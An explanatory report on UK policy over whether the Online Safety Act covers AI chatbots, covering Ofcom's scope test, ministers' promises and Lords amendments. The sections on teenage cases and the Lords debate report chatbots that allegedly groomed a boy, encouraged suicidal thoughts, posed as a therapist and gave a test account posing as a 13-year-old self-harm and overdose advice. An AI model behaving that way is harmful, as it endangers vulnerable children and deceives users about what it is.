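# The UK government's 2025 promise to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act

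## The Online Safety Act and the reports of harm to teenagers

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, using a model trained on large amounts of text to write each reply. By 2025, roughly two-thirds of British children aged 9 to 17 had used one. The Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on illegal and harmful material online, covered only some of these chatbots. Liz Kendall, who headed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), acknowledged this in November and December 2025 and said she would legislate if necessary to close the gap. That promise led into the Crime and Policing Act 2026. She spoke after months of news reports and lawsuits about teenagers who came to harm after long conversations with chatbots.

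### What the Act requires

The Act places duties on companies that run online services. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), sets out which services it covers. A user-to-user service lets people come across content that other users have posted, shared or created, as on a social media platform, a forum or a dating app. A search service, such as Google or Bing, lets people search more than one website or database. Companies that publish pornography online also have duties, chiefly to keep children out. The Act covers a chatbot only if it fits one of these descriptions, and some do not, as the regulator, Ofcom, acknowledges in *AI chatbots and online regulation*.

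User-to-user and search services have illegal content duties, which protect users of every age. A company must assess and reduce the risk that people will use its service for crime or meet criminal content there, and it must have a system for removing such content. For crimes that the Act lists as priority offences, it must also act without waiting for a complaint. These include terrorism, child sexual abuse, extreme pornography and, most relevant to the cases below, intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide.

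The children's safety duties cover content that is legal but harmful to under-18s. A company whose service children are likely to use must keep them away from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and protect them from bullying and depictions of serious violence. Adults may lawfully read much of this, so companies often need to tell adults and children apart by checking or estimating users' ages, which is usually called age assurance.

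Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act. It writes codes of practice, which describe measures a company can take to meet its duties. A parent who finds alarming messages on a child's phone can report them to Ofcom, which does not rule on individual complaints but can use them as evidence of whether a service is doing enough.

Ofcom's *New rules for online services* puts the maximum fine for breaking the Act at £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the biggest technology companies, 10% amounts to billions of pounds. Ofcom can also order a company to take specific steps. In the most severe cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms or advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers limit access to it.

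Almost none of these duties applied when the Act became law on 26 October 2023. The illegal content duties came into force in March 2025. The children's safety duties followed in July 2025, along with the requirement that pornography sites use "highly effective" age assurance. Woodhouse gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

Part of the delay arises because the Act leaves detail to later rules. An Act is primary legislation, which both Houses of Parliament debate and can amend before passing. Regulations are secondary legislation, which a minister makes under a power granted by an Act and which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not rewrite. Such a power changes nothing for companies until a minister uses it. For the maximum fine, the Act fixes the 10%, but separate regulations had to settle how to count "qualifying worldwide revenue". Those came into force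 only on 8 October 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's table *Key online safety measures and status* (2025).

### The cases that put chatbots on the agenda

Sewell Setzer III, an American boy, was 14 when he took his own life in early 2024. He had started using Character.AI, an app for creating and talking with fictional characters, in late spring 2023. After his death, his family found a large number of messages between him and a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, described the messages as romantic and explicit in her first UK interview, for the BBC's *'A predator in your home'* in November 2025. She said they had caused her son's death by encouraging his suicidal thoughts.

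Garcia was the first parent to sue Character.AI alleging wrongful death. Her suit, filed in autumn 2024, also named the company's two founders and Google. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces her sworn testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. She criticised the chatbot's design as much as particular messages. She said that it had presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, that it never told Sewell it was not human when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

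Character.AI told the BBC that it denied the allegations and would not otherwise comment on the litigation. Garcia told the Senate that the company had argued in court that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's messages, and that the court had so far rejected this. She also said the company had withheld her son's last messages from her as trade secrets, although her lawyers had seen them. The existence of the conversations is well documented, and Garcia attached examples to her written statement. The two sides dispute whether the conversations caused the death and whether the company is liable for it.

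Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used a different sort of product. ChatGPT is OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, not a companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character). He took his own life in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. His father, Matthew Raine, told the same Senate hearing that ChatGPT had spent months coaching his son towards suicide, an allegation the hearing was not a place to test. No company gave evidence that day. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said executives from Meta and other firms had declined his invitation. The Raine case made it harder to treat the danger as limited to role-play apps, and a law aimed only at companion chatbots would not have covered it.

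A British family spoke to the BBC about their autistic son, anonymously to protect him. He was 13 and being bullied at school when he turned to Character.AI for friendship. His mother says a chatbot "groomed" him between October 2023 and June 2024. The family shared messages with the BBC, which quoted several of them, so the public record includes some of the text as well as the mother's description.

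The early messages were sympathetic. One responded to the boy's worries about bullying, and a later one thanked him for his trust. The messages then declared love for him and criticised his parents for restricting him too much. Next they became sexually explicit. In the end they encouraged him to run away, and some mentioned him and the chatbot being together in the afterlife, which the BBC said seemed to suggest suicide. His mother had checked his computer several times and seen nothing wrong. His older brother discovered that he had installed a VPN, software that disguises a user's connection, to reach the app. Character.AI said it could not comment on the case.

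A mother from Texas, who testified to the Senate as "Jane Doe", told a similar story. Her son, also autistic, had downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it for ages 12 and over. She said he later harmed himself and was living in a residential treatment centre. She too had used parental controls and limited screen time. Two accounts do not establish how often this happens, but in both, attentive parents saw nothing until late, which weakens the argument that supervision at home is enough.

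None of these cases tested the Online Safety Act. Three of the families live in the United States, where the Act does not apply. The British boy's conversations began in the month the Act received Royal Assent and ended nine months before its first safety duties came into force, so no company could have breached those duties in his case. His case did raise the question of whether the Act would cover the same conversations if they took place after July 2025.

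Character.AI acted before any UK authority required it to. By the time of the BBC interview, it had announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters and would introduce new age assurance. The company presented this as part of its commitment to safety and said it hoped the change would settle the concerns some people had raised about younger users. Garcia welcomed the decision but called it bittersweet.

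This was a large concession because it withdrew the app's central feature from a whole age group, but it was voluntary, so the company could later reverse it. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), dated 12 October, Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in order to sell itself. Under this US procedure, a firm keeps trading under a court's supervision. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported the filing in the context of the lawsuits from families.

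On 2 December 2026 Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of its app, brand and AI models. In the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. The sale was not yet final. US state regulators were opposing it ahead of a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), which reported that the sale included 21 million user accounts. Whether teenagers stay shut out of open-ended chat will depend on the new owner and the law in each country.

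### How many children use chatbots

Individual cases cannot show how widespread chatbot use is. The British debate in 2025 took its evidence on that mostly from Internet Matters, a group that advises families on online safety. Its July 2025 report, *Me, Myself, & AI*, drew on a survey of 1,000 children and 2,000 parents in the UK. The accompanying summary, *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go-to for millions of children*, says that 64% of children use AI chatbots. Among those users, 35% said that talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend. Six in ten parents worried that their children believed chatbots were real people. The most popular chatbots were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Snapchat's My AI, so most of this use was not on companion apps.

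Ofcom published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) on 24 November 2026, a year after Kendall's promise. It had surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish education site Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who used the internet said they had used a chatbot in the previous six months. (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% for ages 11 to 17, which does not match the other accounts of the survey.) Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day. Among adults, 64% had recently used a chatbot, based on a separate sample of 2,081 people in Great Britain, according to a Bangla-language article by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026).

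Use probably grew between the 2025 survey (64%) and the 2026 survey (81%), a little over a year later. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two surveys covered slightly different ages and Ofcom's percentage leaves out children who are not online.

The figures on companionship are hard to compare directly because the surveys asked different questions. In Ofcom's survey, 53% of child users turned to chatbots for schoolwork and only 9% for company or someone to talk to. That 9% is equivalent to about 7% of all children online. Internet Matters' figure is much higher, at 35%, but Ofcom asked children why they used a chatbot, while Internet Matters asked what talking to one was like. A child who opens ChatGPT for homework may come to find it friendly without having looked for company. Role-play was more common than the 9% would suggest. According to bdnews24.com, slightly more than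 a third of those aged 13 to 17 had tried it with a chatbot, which included asking it to behave like a person.

Neither survey measured harm. Ofcom published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, alongside its figures. Drawing on that paper, Children of the Digital Age says the danger may lie in how a conversation develops over weeks rather than in any single reply. The British boy's messages fit that description. The first ones, read alone, contain nothing that a filter for illegal or harmful content is meant to stop.

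## Which chatbots the Act covered, and the dispute over the answer

The Online Safety Act has no separate category for chatbots, so whether it would cover conversations like the British boy's depends on what else the app can do. Ofcom explained its reading of the Act in an open letter to companies in November 2024 and a public explainer in December 2025. Between the two, ministers, MPs and campaigners argued about whether the Act covered chatbots, and they often meant different things by the question.

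### Ofcom's reading, from the letter to the explainer

Ofcom wrote its letter of 8 November 2024 after Sewell Setzer's death and after users of a chatbot platform had created characters that imitated dead British children. The children included Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after seeing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, a murdered 16-year-old.

In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom applied the Act's existing definitions to chatbots. A service counts as user-to-user if it lets people share a chatbot's text, images or videos with one another, talk to a chatbot together in a group chat, or build their own characters and add them to a library for others to use. Ofcom treats whatever these user-made characters write as user-generated content, which the duties on user-to-user services cover. A company therefore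 cannot escape those duties by arguing that its software wrote the words.

A chatbot that gives live results from the web is a search service, whether it belongs to a search engine or stands alone. Ofcom's example was a tool that answers a health question with live results from medical advice sites and patient forums. A service with AI tools that can generate pornographic material must use highly effective age assurance.

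The letter told companies what the Act covered and left them to infer what it did not. Ofcom filled that in on 18 December 2025, after Kendall had asked it to state what it expected of chatbot companies. Under the test in Ofcom's explainer, the Act does not regulate a chatbot if it:

- allows people to interact only with the chatbot itself and with no other users;
- does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds; and
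- cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot is outside the Act only if it meets all three conditions. Chatbots covered by the Act do not all have the same duties. The illegal content and children's safety duties apply only to user-to-user and search services. If the Act covers a chatbot only because it can generate pornography, its maker has to do no more than check users' ages, and does not have to assess, for example, whether the bot encourages adults to take their own lives.

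The pornography condition is also narrow. Ofcom describes the duty as applying to pornographic images, video or audio. On that wording, a chatbot that produces only text would not trigger it, however sexually explicit its messages were.

Even so, the condition gives Ofcom some power over companion chatbots. After publishing the explainer, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd over age checks on the company's AI character service. Opening an investigation does not mean Ofcom has found a breach. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* puts the service's UK audience in late 2025 at between 100,000 and 300,000 people a month.

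### The test applied to five chatbots

Character.AI, a companion app with a library of user-made characters, is a user-to-user service because people can talk to characters that others have created. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 answer in which the government interprets the Act the same way. If the British boy's conversations had taken place after July 2025, the company would have owed him both the illegal content duties and the children's safety duties. It is less clear whether the Act covers a character that its creator keeps private or one that the company wrote itself, because Ofcom's reasoning depends on one user making a character available to another, and the letter does not address those cases.

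A bot inside a messaging app, such as Snapchat's My AI, is harder to classify. The app is almost certainly a user-to-user service. As Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains, the Act exempts services whose users can exchange only emails, SMS or MMS messages, or one-to-one live voice calls, and an app that carries photos and group chats over the internet does more than that. Ofcom says in its explainer that the rules cover a chatbot that is part of a user-to-user service.

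The company's duties to a user in a private exchange with its own bot are less clear. The letter defines user-generated content as something other users can encounter, and nobody else encounters a private reply unless the user forwards it. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director of online safety strategy delivery, told MPs in April 2025 that merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not" a form of interaction the Act captured. His answer is hard to reconcile with a plain statement that the rules cover the bot. A company could accept that its app is regulated and still dispute that any of its duties cover a harmful reply seen by one child.

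An assistant that searches the live web for every answer is the easiest of the five to classify. It is a search service, and has the duties of one, if it searches more than one site or database. A shop's help bot that searches only the shop's own website would fall outside the definition.

A standalone companion chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets Ofcom's three conditions: it talks only with its user and offers no sharing with other users, it answers from its own model without searching, and it cannot generate pornography. Its maker could design it to act as a teenager's girlfriend or therapist without owing that teenager any duty under the Act. Two apps could send a child identical messages, and the Act would cover only the one where another user had written the character's description. The conditions also give companies a reason to remove sharing features, since doing so could take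 a product out of regulation without making its conversations any safer.

The last case, a general assistant that searches only sometimes, probably matters to the most people, because ChatGPT and its rivals work this way. The Act's definition depends on what a service enables users to do, which suggests that an assistant able to search is a search service even when it doesn't search. But the duties do not necessarily extend to replies the model composes without searching. Adam Raine's parents allege harm from months of conversation in which he confided in ChatGPT, and a chatbot can hold that kind of conversation without searching. If the assistant also offers group chats or lets users share its output, it is a user-to-user service as well, but that raises the same difficulty over private replies as the messaging-app bot. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, Ofcom has acknowledged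 that assistants like ChatGPT fall in a grey area, and Bunting said the regulator judges them "case by case".

In November 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked the government how the Act's safety measures applied to conversations in which the chatbot had made no online search. In her reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the Act regulated chatbots that let users share content and chatbots that searched live websites, and that more than 100,000 services were in scope, many of them with chatbots. She did not say how the Act applied when there was no search, but she added that Kendall had asked the department to find out what gaps there were, "if any".

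The following month, DSIT was asked in another question to assess what proportion of chatbots used search. On 15 December Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "continues to assess the prevalence and nature of chatbot services", according to Parallel Parliament. He gave no figure. Ministers were by then considering changing the law to close the gap, but it is unclear whether they knew how many chatbots fell into it.

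### Two answers in one morning

The dispute over the Act's reach became public through an inquiry into misinformation by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Labour's Chi Onwurah. The inquiry began after the riots of summer 2024, when false claims spread online about the man who murdered three girls in Southport. The MPs worried that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, would make the next such crisis worse.

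The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Ofcom and then DSIT on 29 April 2025, and the two sounded far apart in the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025). Bunting said that the character services linked with recent harm came under the Act in some circumstances but not necessarily in all. Onwurah asked him to confirm that models such as ChatGPT were not in any category of system that the Act made Ofcom responsible for. He confirmed it, adding that the Act would cover their output where people shared it, and answered "Correct" when she said this seemed to be a large gap.

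Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a minister at DSIT, gave evidence next and said that the Act did cover generative AI, because Parliament had designed it to be technology-neutral. When Onwurah raised ChatGPT, Jones answered that a service had to meet the Act's qualifying conditions, but that many AI-generated posts would qualify because of how people shared them. Her official, Talitha Rowland, then went through the routes in Ofcom's letter and conceded that the coverage was "not totally comprehensive".

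By the end of the session, the two sides had described much the same law. Jones was talking mainly about AI-generated material that people post on social media, which the Act covers. Bunting was talking mainly about the services that generate it, which the Act covers only in part. But anyone who heard only the minister's first answer could reasonably have concluded that the Act regulated ChatGPT in the same way as Facebook.

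On the same day, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, accused Ofcom of a "muddled and confused" response to chatbots. LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns* (2025) links the criticism to a Wall Street Journal investigation of Meta's chatbots the week before. The charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, said that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal content duties. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) reports him saying that if the Act had loopholes, Ofcom should "stop dodging the question" and explain how to close them.

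The charge was partly unfair, because Ofcom had said in its letter five months earlier that services with user-made characters or live search would have to assess and reduce the risk of harmful content. Burrows had a stronger case on private conversations between one person and one bot. Ofcom had not addressed them in the letter, and even Bunting used the word "probably" when answering MPs about them that day.

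### The committee's finding and the government's refusal

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, on 11 July 2025. It found that the Act was "already out of date" because it failed to deal adequately with generative AI, a finding quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). The committee attributed this failure to the Act's focus on particular technologies and types of content, and would have preferred regulation based on principles or outcomes. The MPs also complained of apparent "contradiction and confusion" between Ofcom and ministers, and said they expected the two to be fully aligned in their understanding of the Act.

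The report added to the confusion by treating the Act's numbered categories, which impose extra duties on certain services, as if they decided which services the Act covered. A user-to-user or search service has the basic safety duties whether or not it falls into one of those categories. This mistake does not affect the committee's main point, since a standalone chatbot is neither a user-to-user service nor a search service.

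The committee recommended legislation to cover generative AI platforms. Companies would have to give Ofcom risk assessments of what different prompts could produce, and explain how their models handled sensitive topics and what guardrails they had. They would also have to keep inappropriate or harmful output from children and give users a way to complain. These duties would apply to the AI product itself, so coverage would no longer depend on whether a companion chatbot had a character library or a search function. The MPs were mainly concerned with misinformation, but their proposal would also have closed the gap in the Act's coverage of companion chatbots.

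The government turned it down, arguing that the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services, in a response that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 17 October 2025. Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, a law firm's summary, says that ministers pointed instead to the work of Ofcom and of the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns* reported Onwurah's reply that the committee was "not convinced".

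Her scepticism was justified. The government's statement was true of AI-generated posts and some chatbots, but it did not address a recommendation about the rest, and a DSIT official had told the committee in April that the coverage was incomplete. Less than four weeks later, the government's tone had changed. On 12 November, Onwurah asked in the Commons when the Act covered advice from a chatbot. Narayan said the government was still reviewing the Act's scope and would report its findings to the House, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025).

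### Weak enforcement or a gap in the law

The Molly Rose Foundation had meanwhile asked Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, to investigate Meta, a case in which the Act's scope was less of an obstacle. News reports had revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta had then announced interim changes to how it trained the bots to respond to teenagers. Companies had been due to complete their assessments of risks to children by 25 July 2025, and the charity argued that Meta may have broken the law by dealing with a foreseeable risk only after the press exposed it. The charity also asked why none of Ofcom's 40 or more investigations under the Act concerned a large platform owned by one of the biggest technology companies.

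This complaint was stronger than the one in April because Meta's social media platforms are user-to-user services. The company therefore had to carry out risk assessments, whatever the legal status of a bot's private replies. Ofcom could examine those assessments without any new law.

Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex whose work contributed to the Act, told the BBC in November 2025 that the law was clear but did not match the market. Parliament had written it for services where people come across each other's posts or search for information, but companies were now selling conversation with a machine. She was right about standalone companion chatbots, so Ofcom could not have brought them under the Act by issuing guidance. Her description fits less well with assistants that occasionally search, or with private bots in messaging apps, where Ofcom itself found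 the position unclear.

Ofcom told its critics that it could act only on harms the Act covers, using the powers it had. It wrote in the December explainer that any change to those powers was a matter for government and Parliament, and that it was supporting the government as it considered one. This was a fair reply about standalone chatbots, but it did not address the foundation's complaint about Meta, which concerned powers Ofcom already had.

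## What ministers promised in November and December 2025, and how campaigners responded

In early November 2025, ministers were still defending the Act's coverage of chatbots. On 3 December, Kendall told MPs that some chatbots fell outside the Act and that she would legislate if she had to. Other ministers used weaker language than Kendall, both before and after that date.

### From "if there are any gaps" to an admission

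On 4 November, peers questioned a health minister about people who turn to chatbots during a mental health crisis, according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. One peer asked the minister to confirm that Ofcom would treat ChatGPT as a search engine. The minister did not answer directly about ChatGPT but said Ofcom would regulate any AI service that searched the live internet. The minister later urged peers to "keep away from the idea that AI services are escaping regulation".

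On new measures, the minister said only that the government would "not hesitate to act" if evidence showed it needed to. DSIT gave the BBC nearly the same sentence that month, and ministers kept repeating it until Christmas. It committed them to very little, because nobody said what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

Narayan went a little further in the Commons on 12 November, though he still promised only to investigate. He said Kendall had commissioned work on whether the legislation had gaps, and that "robust action" would follow if it did, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson told him that Ofcom's reading left out one-to-one conversations, where some of the most acute harms occurred. Narayan agreed to work with Ofcom on this and report back "at the earliest opportunity".

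Kendall was more direct on 20 November, when she told the Guardian that any chatbots the Act did not properly cover "will have to be". She did not say how the government would do this. Five days later, Baroness Lloyd was still telling the Lords that the department was looking for gaps, "if any".

### Kendall's evidence on 3 December

Kendall told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she had asked officials whether the Act covered all AI chatbots, and that her understanding from their work was that it did not (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). She was now "looking at how we will cover them", and added, "If that requires legislation, then that is what we will do." Emily Darlington, a Labour member of the committee, had asked her about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Kendall used part of her answer to report on chatbots because Onwurah had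 raised them the month before.

Lauren Sullivan, another Labour MP, later asked whether there would be a further Online Safety Act to deal with the "big glaring issues". Kendall answered that the existing Act would not be fully in force until autumn 2027 and that the government had to use it. But she said she was "especially worried about AI chatbots" and would "act to fill those gaps", and she repeated the sentence about legislation almost word for word.

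She committed more firmly to covering the missing chatbots than to legislating, although imposing binding duties on the makers of any chatbots that officials found to be outside the Act would almost certainly need a change in the law. The "if" in her promise to legislate mattered more politically than legally, because it left the government free to rely on voluntary changes by companies, or to decide later that the gap was too small to be worth a bill.

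Kendall did not name a bill, give a date, define the chatbots she meant or say which duties their makers would have. The choice of duties was important because the illegal content duties alone would not stop a chatbot from promoting an eating disorder to a 14-year-old. Her statement of intent to the committee created no power to make rules and gave companies no new legal duties.

She also gave the committee only a one-line summary of what her officials had found, although Narayan had promised that the government would report the findings to the House. On 20 January 2026, Kendall described the gap more precisely, in terms close to those of Ofcom's explainer, but she was still "considering how we fill those gaps", according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones and Social Media* (2026).

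The December statement came with three practical steps. Kendall said she would ask Ofcom to set out what it expected of chatbot companies and what action would follow where the Act applied. Her department would hold an event in the new year with the NSPCC, a children's charity, on AI and keeping children safe online. It would also run a campaign in Yorkshire and the Midlands encouraging parents to talk to their children about online risks, including chatbots, though the parents in the cases that had prompted the debate had already been checking computers and limiting screen time. All three steps could start without Parliament, but none would bind the maker of a standalone chatbot.

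At the end of the session, Onwurah asked Kendall for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill. Kendall said she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" and did not favour one all-encompassing bill. Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no." Kendall's preference could have helped efforts to regulate chatbots as easily as hindered them. A general AI bill would have brought in disputes over copyright and the most advanced models, while a narrow clause could be added to a suitable bill already before Parliament.

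The specialist press did not report a firm pledge. Hersey (2025) wrote in *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* that new legislation "could be required". The law firm CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) said the government was considering tougher regulation. Kendall's press statement was milder than her evidence. In the extracts published in UKTN's *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from AI chatbots*, she urged Ofcom to use its existing powers and said she was "also considering what more can be done".

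Kendall was openly impatient with Ofcom, telling the committee that she wanted it to use its powers and the Act to take effect quickly, and that going round in circles was "deeply frustrating for people". When MPs complained that Ofcom would not demand information about social media algorithms unless somebody complained first, she said it already had the power to ask, and offered to send in a complaint herself. But Ofcom was not responsible for all of the delay. Kendall acknowledged that Parliament had set deadlines for the duties on illegal content and child protection, but not for sorting services into the categories that carry extra duties.

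### Weaker wording before Christmas

On 10 December, a week after Kendall's evidence, Narayan responded to a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety. These debates let MPs raise a subject with a minister but cannot end in a vote. He said the government would "look at what more can be done" about the emerging risks of chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). On calls for a general AI law, he said the government did not speculate about legislation.

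Narayan then invited MPs to write to him with any views on where the Act left out chatbots in ways that created risk. *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025) took its headline from this request. The request was odd because Kendall had just reported that officials had found a gap, and the Liberal Democrats had described it to Narayan in November.

His written answer of 22 December was weaker still. A member had asked whether the department would review the classification of chatbots as search services. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government would "further consider the role of chatbots and how they interact with" the Act, and would take action where evidence showed it was necessary. He did not mention the officials' finding or the possibility of legislation.

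This was probably not a retreat. Written answers tend to avoid new commitments, and Kendall told the Commons in January that she would take further action if needed. But Narayan's answers alone gave companies little reason to expect a new law.

On 15 December, Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, told Ian Murray, another DSIT minister, that even where the Act covered chatbots, it did not cover newer harms such as emotional dependence. Murray said he did not disagree, and that the government would act on chatbots "if the evidence shows us that we have to". Later in the same speech, he said Kendall would not allow chatbots to affect young people's mental health, which went well beyond anything she had told the committee. The speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025).

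Murray also explained why waiting for the Act's built-in review would not help much. The law requires the Secretary of State to review the regime between two and five years after its main duties are fully in force, so the government would complete it in 2029 at the earliest.

### What campaigners asked for

Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation had complained about Ofcom's handling of chatbots since April, and by November he was also blaming ministers. He told the BBC that Ofcom and ministers had been too slow to clarify how far the Act covered chatbots, and that the delay had "allowed preventable harm to remain unchecked". He said politicians seemed unable to learn from a decade of social media. Ian Russell, Molly's father, said he had lost trust in Ofcom's leadership.

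Kendall answered part of Burrows's complaint in her evidence, since a minister had at last said plainly that the Act did not cover every chatbot. She did not resolve Russell's complaint, because she was asking for quicker and firmer enforcement from the same leadership he no longer trusted.

Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, responded to the 3 December evidence two months later in a briefing, *AI Chatbots* (2026). It quoted Kendall's words, welcomed them, and asked the government to publish which chatbots the Act does not cover and why. The charity wanted the Act to cover every chatbot platform, whether or not the platform worked as a search engine or a user-to-user service, and wanted dedicated guidance from Ofcom.

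The charity called for tougher rules, but it also reported that some people who had used chatbots found them private, always available and easier to talk to than a person, at a time when NHS waiting lists were long and therapy was expensive. It therefore wanted the government to shorten those waits too. It warned that people who had become attached to a chatbot could suffer if a company suddenly withdrew it. It also said that children should have no access to emotionally responsive companions, a restriction Kendall had not proposed on 3 December.

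Unlike these critics, the NSPCC had been chosen by the department as a partner for the new year event. UKTN reported that technology companies, experts and young people would also take part.

### Kidron's amendments and the test of ChatGPT

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer (one who belongs to no party) and longtime campaigner for children's safety online, wanted to change the law without waiting for the government. On 16 October, before the ministerial statements above, she told peers that she would use the Crime and Policing Bill, a Home Office bill then going through the Lords, to deal with chatbots that suggest or facilitate crime. Her speeches are in Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

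The Lords debated three of her amendments on 27 November, at committee stage, when peers examine a bill in detail. Amendment 266 would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess the risk of their services being used to create sexual abuse images of children. Providers regulated by the Online Safety Act would have had to agree safety measures with Ofcom. Other providers would have had to agree them with the National Crime Agency, and would have committed an offence if they failed to. The maximum penalty was the same as under the Act.

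This design avoided the argument over scope, because every provider would have had to answer to one body or the other. But the amendment dealt only with images of child sexual abuse, so it would have placed no new duty on the provider of a text-only companion chatbot that encouraged a teenager to take his own life.

Amendments 479 and 480 dealt more directly with chatbots. According to Beeban Kidron's website, she sought clarification on whether the Act covered large language models, the type of AI behind most chatbots, and proposed an offence for harmful chatbots used by children. In the debate, Baroness Boycott said some companies argued that generative AI was a search service and others that it was not (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The Children's Commissioner for England backed a Kidron amendment to bring generative AI services within Ofcom's codes on illegal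 content and on protecting children.

Viscount Colville of Culross, who supported the amendments, described a test by the Online Safety Act Network, which follows how the Act is working. Researchers opened a ChatGPT-5 account posing as a 13-year-old. Within two minutes, the chatbot was discussing mental health and eating disorders and giving advice about self-harm. Within 40 minutes, it had produced a list of pills for an overdose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

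It is not certain who ran this test. In the Lords exchange of 4 November, another peer had given the same two timings but credited them to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and added that ChatGPT wrote suicide notes after 72 minutes. The two peers were probably describing the same research.

The result is serious, whoever ran the test, because a single success shows that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail with a user who appeared to be 13. It does not show how often they would fail with real children, because neither peer said what the researchers typed, how many attempts they made or how often the chatbot refused. The peers also did not say whether ChatGPT had searched the web for its answers, which, on Ofcom's reading of the Act, could affect whether OpenAI had breached any duty.

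Colville's other example, Replika, fitted the legal gap better. It is a companion chatbot that creates a character for one user, who he said cannot share it with anyone else. He told peers that 2% of children aged 9 to 17 had used Replika and 18% had heard of it. The 2% is small compared with ChatGPT's figure, but it still amounts to many thousands of children using a product that appeared to fall outside the Act.

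Lord Hanson of Flint, replying for the Home Office, said many chatbots were within the Act. Colville interrupted to ask about Replika, and Hanson said he would take the point away to consider, since parts of the subject belonged to other departments. He also objected that the amendments did not fit the Act's enforcement system, in which Ofcom mainly uses civil penalties and prosecutes only where those are insufficient.

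He had a point about the fit, because a criminal offence would have to define a harmful chatbot precisely enough for a company to know when it was breaking the law, while a regulator can adjust its codes as products change. But an offence could apply to Replika without anyone first deciding whether Replika was a search service.

Kidron was unimpressed, saying that officials had used the same arguments about legal and practical difficulty to keep the offence in Clause 63 out of two earlier bills. The clause, which dealt with AI image generators made for child sexual abuse, was now government policy. When Hanson asked her to withdraw her amendment, she told him that the peers behind it would return to the issue. Six days later, Kendall gave MPs the general answer that Hanson had been unable to give about Replika. The bill was still in the Lords, where the dispute over Kidron's approach continued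 in 2026.

### Objections to a wider Act

The strongest public opposition was to the Online Safety Act as a whole. More than 550,000 people signed a petition to repeal it, which MPs debated on 15 December. The government had said in July, in its response on UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act*, that it had no plans to repeal the Act, and Murray repeated this. The petitioners mainly complained that the Act reached too far, for example by burdening small volunteer-run forums. The Internet Society's *Briefing* (2025) for the debate raised privacy concerns about the outside companies that check users' ages. Those concerns would also apply to chatbots if a new law required them to tell adults and children apart.

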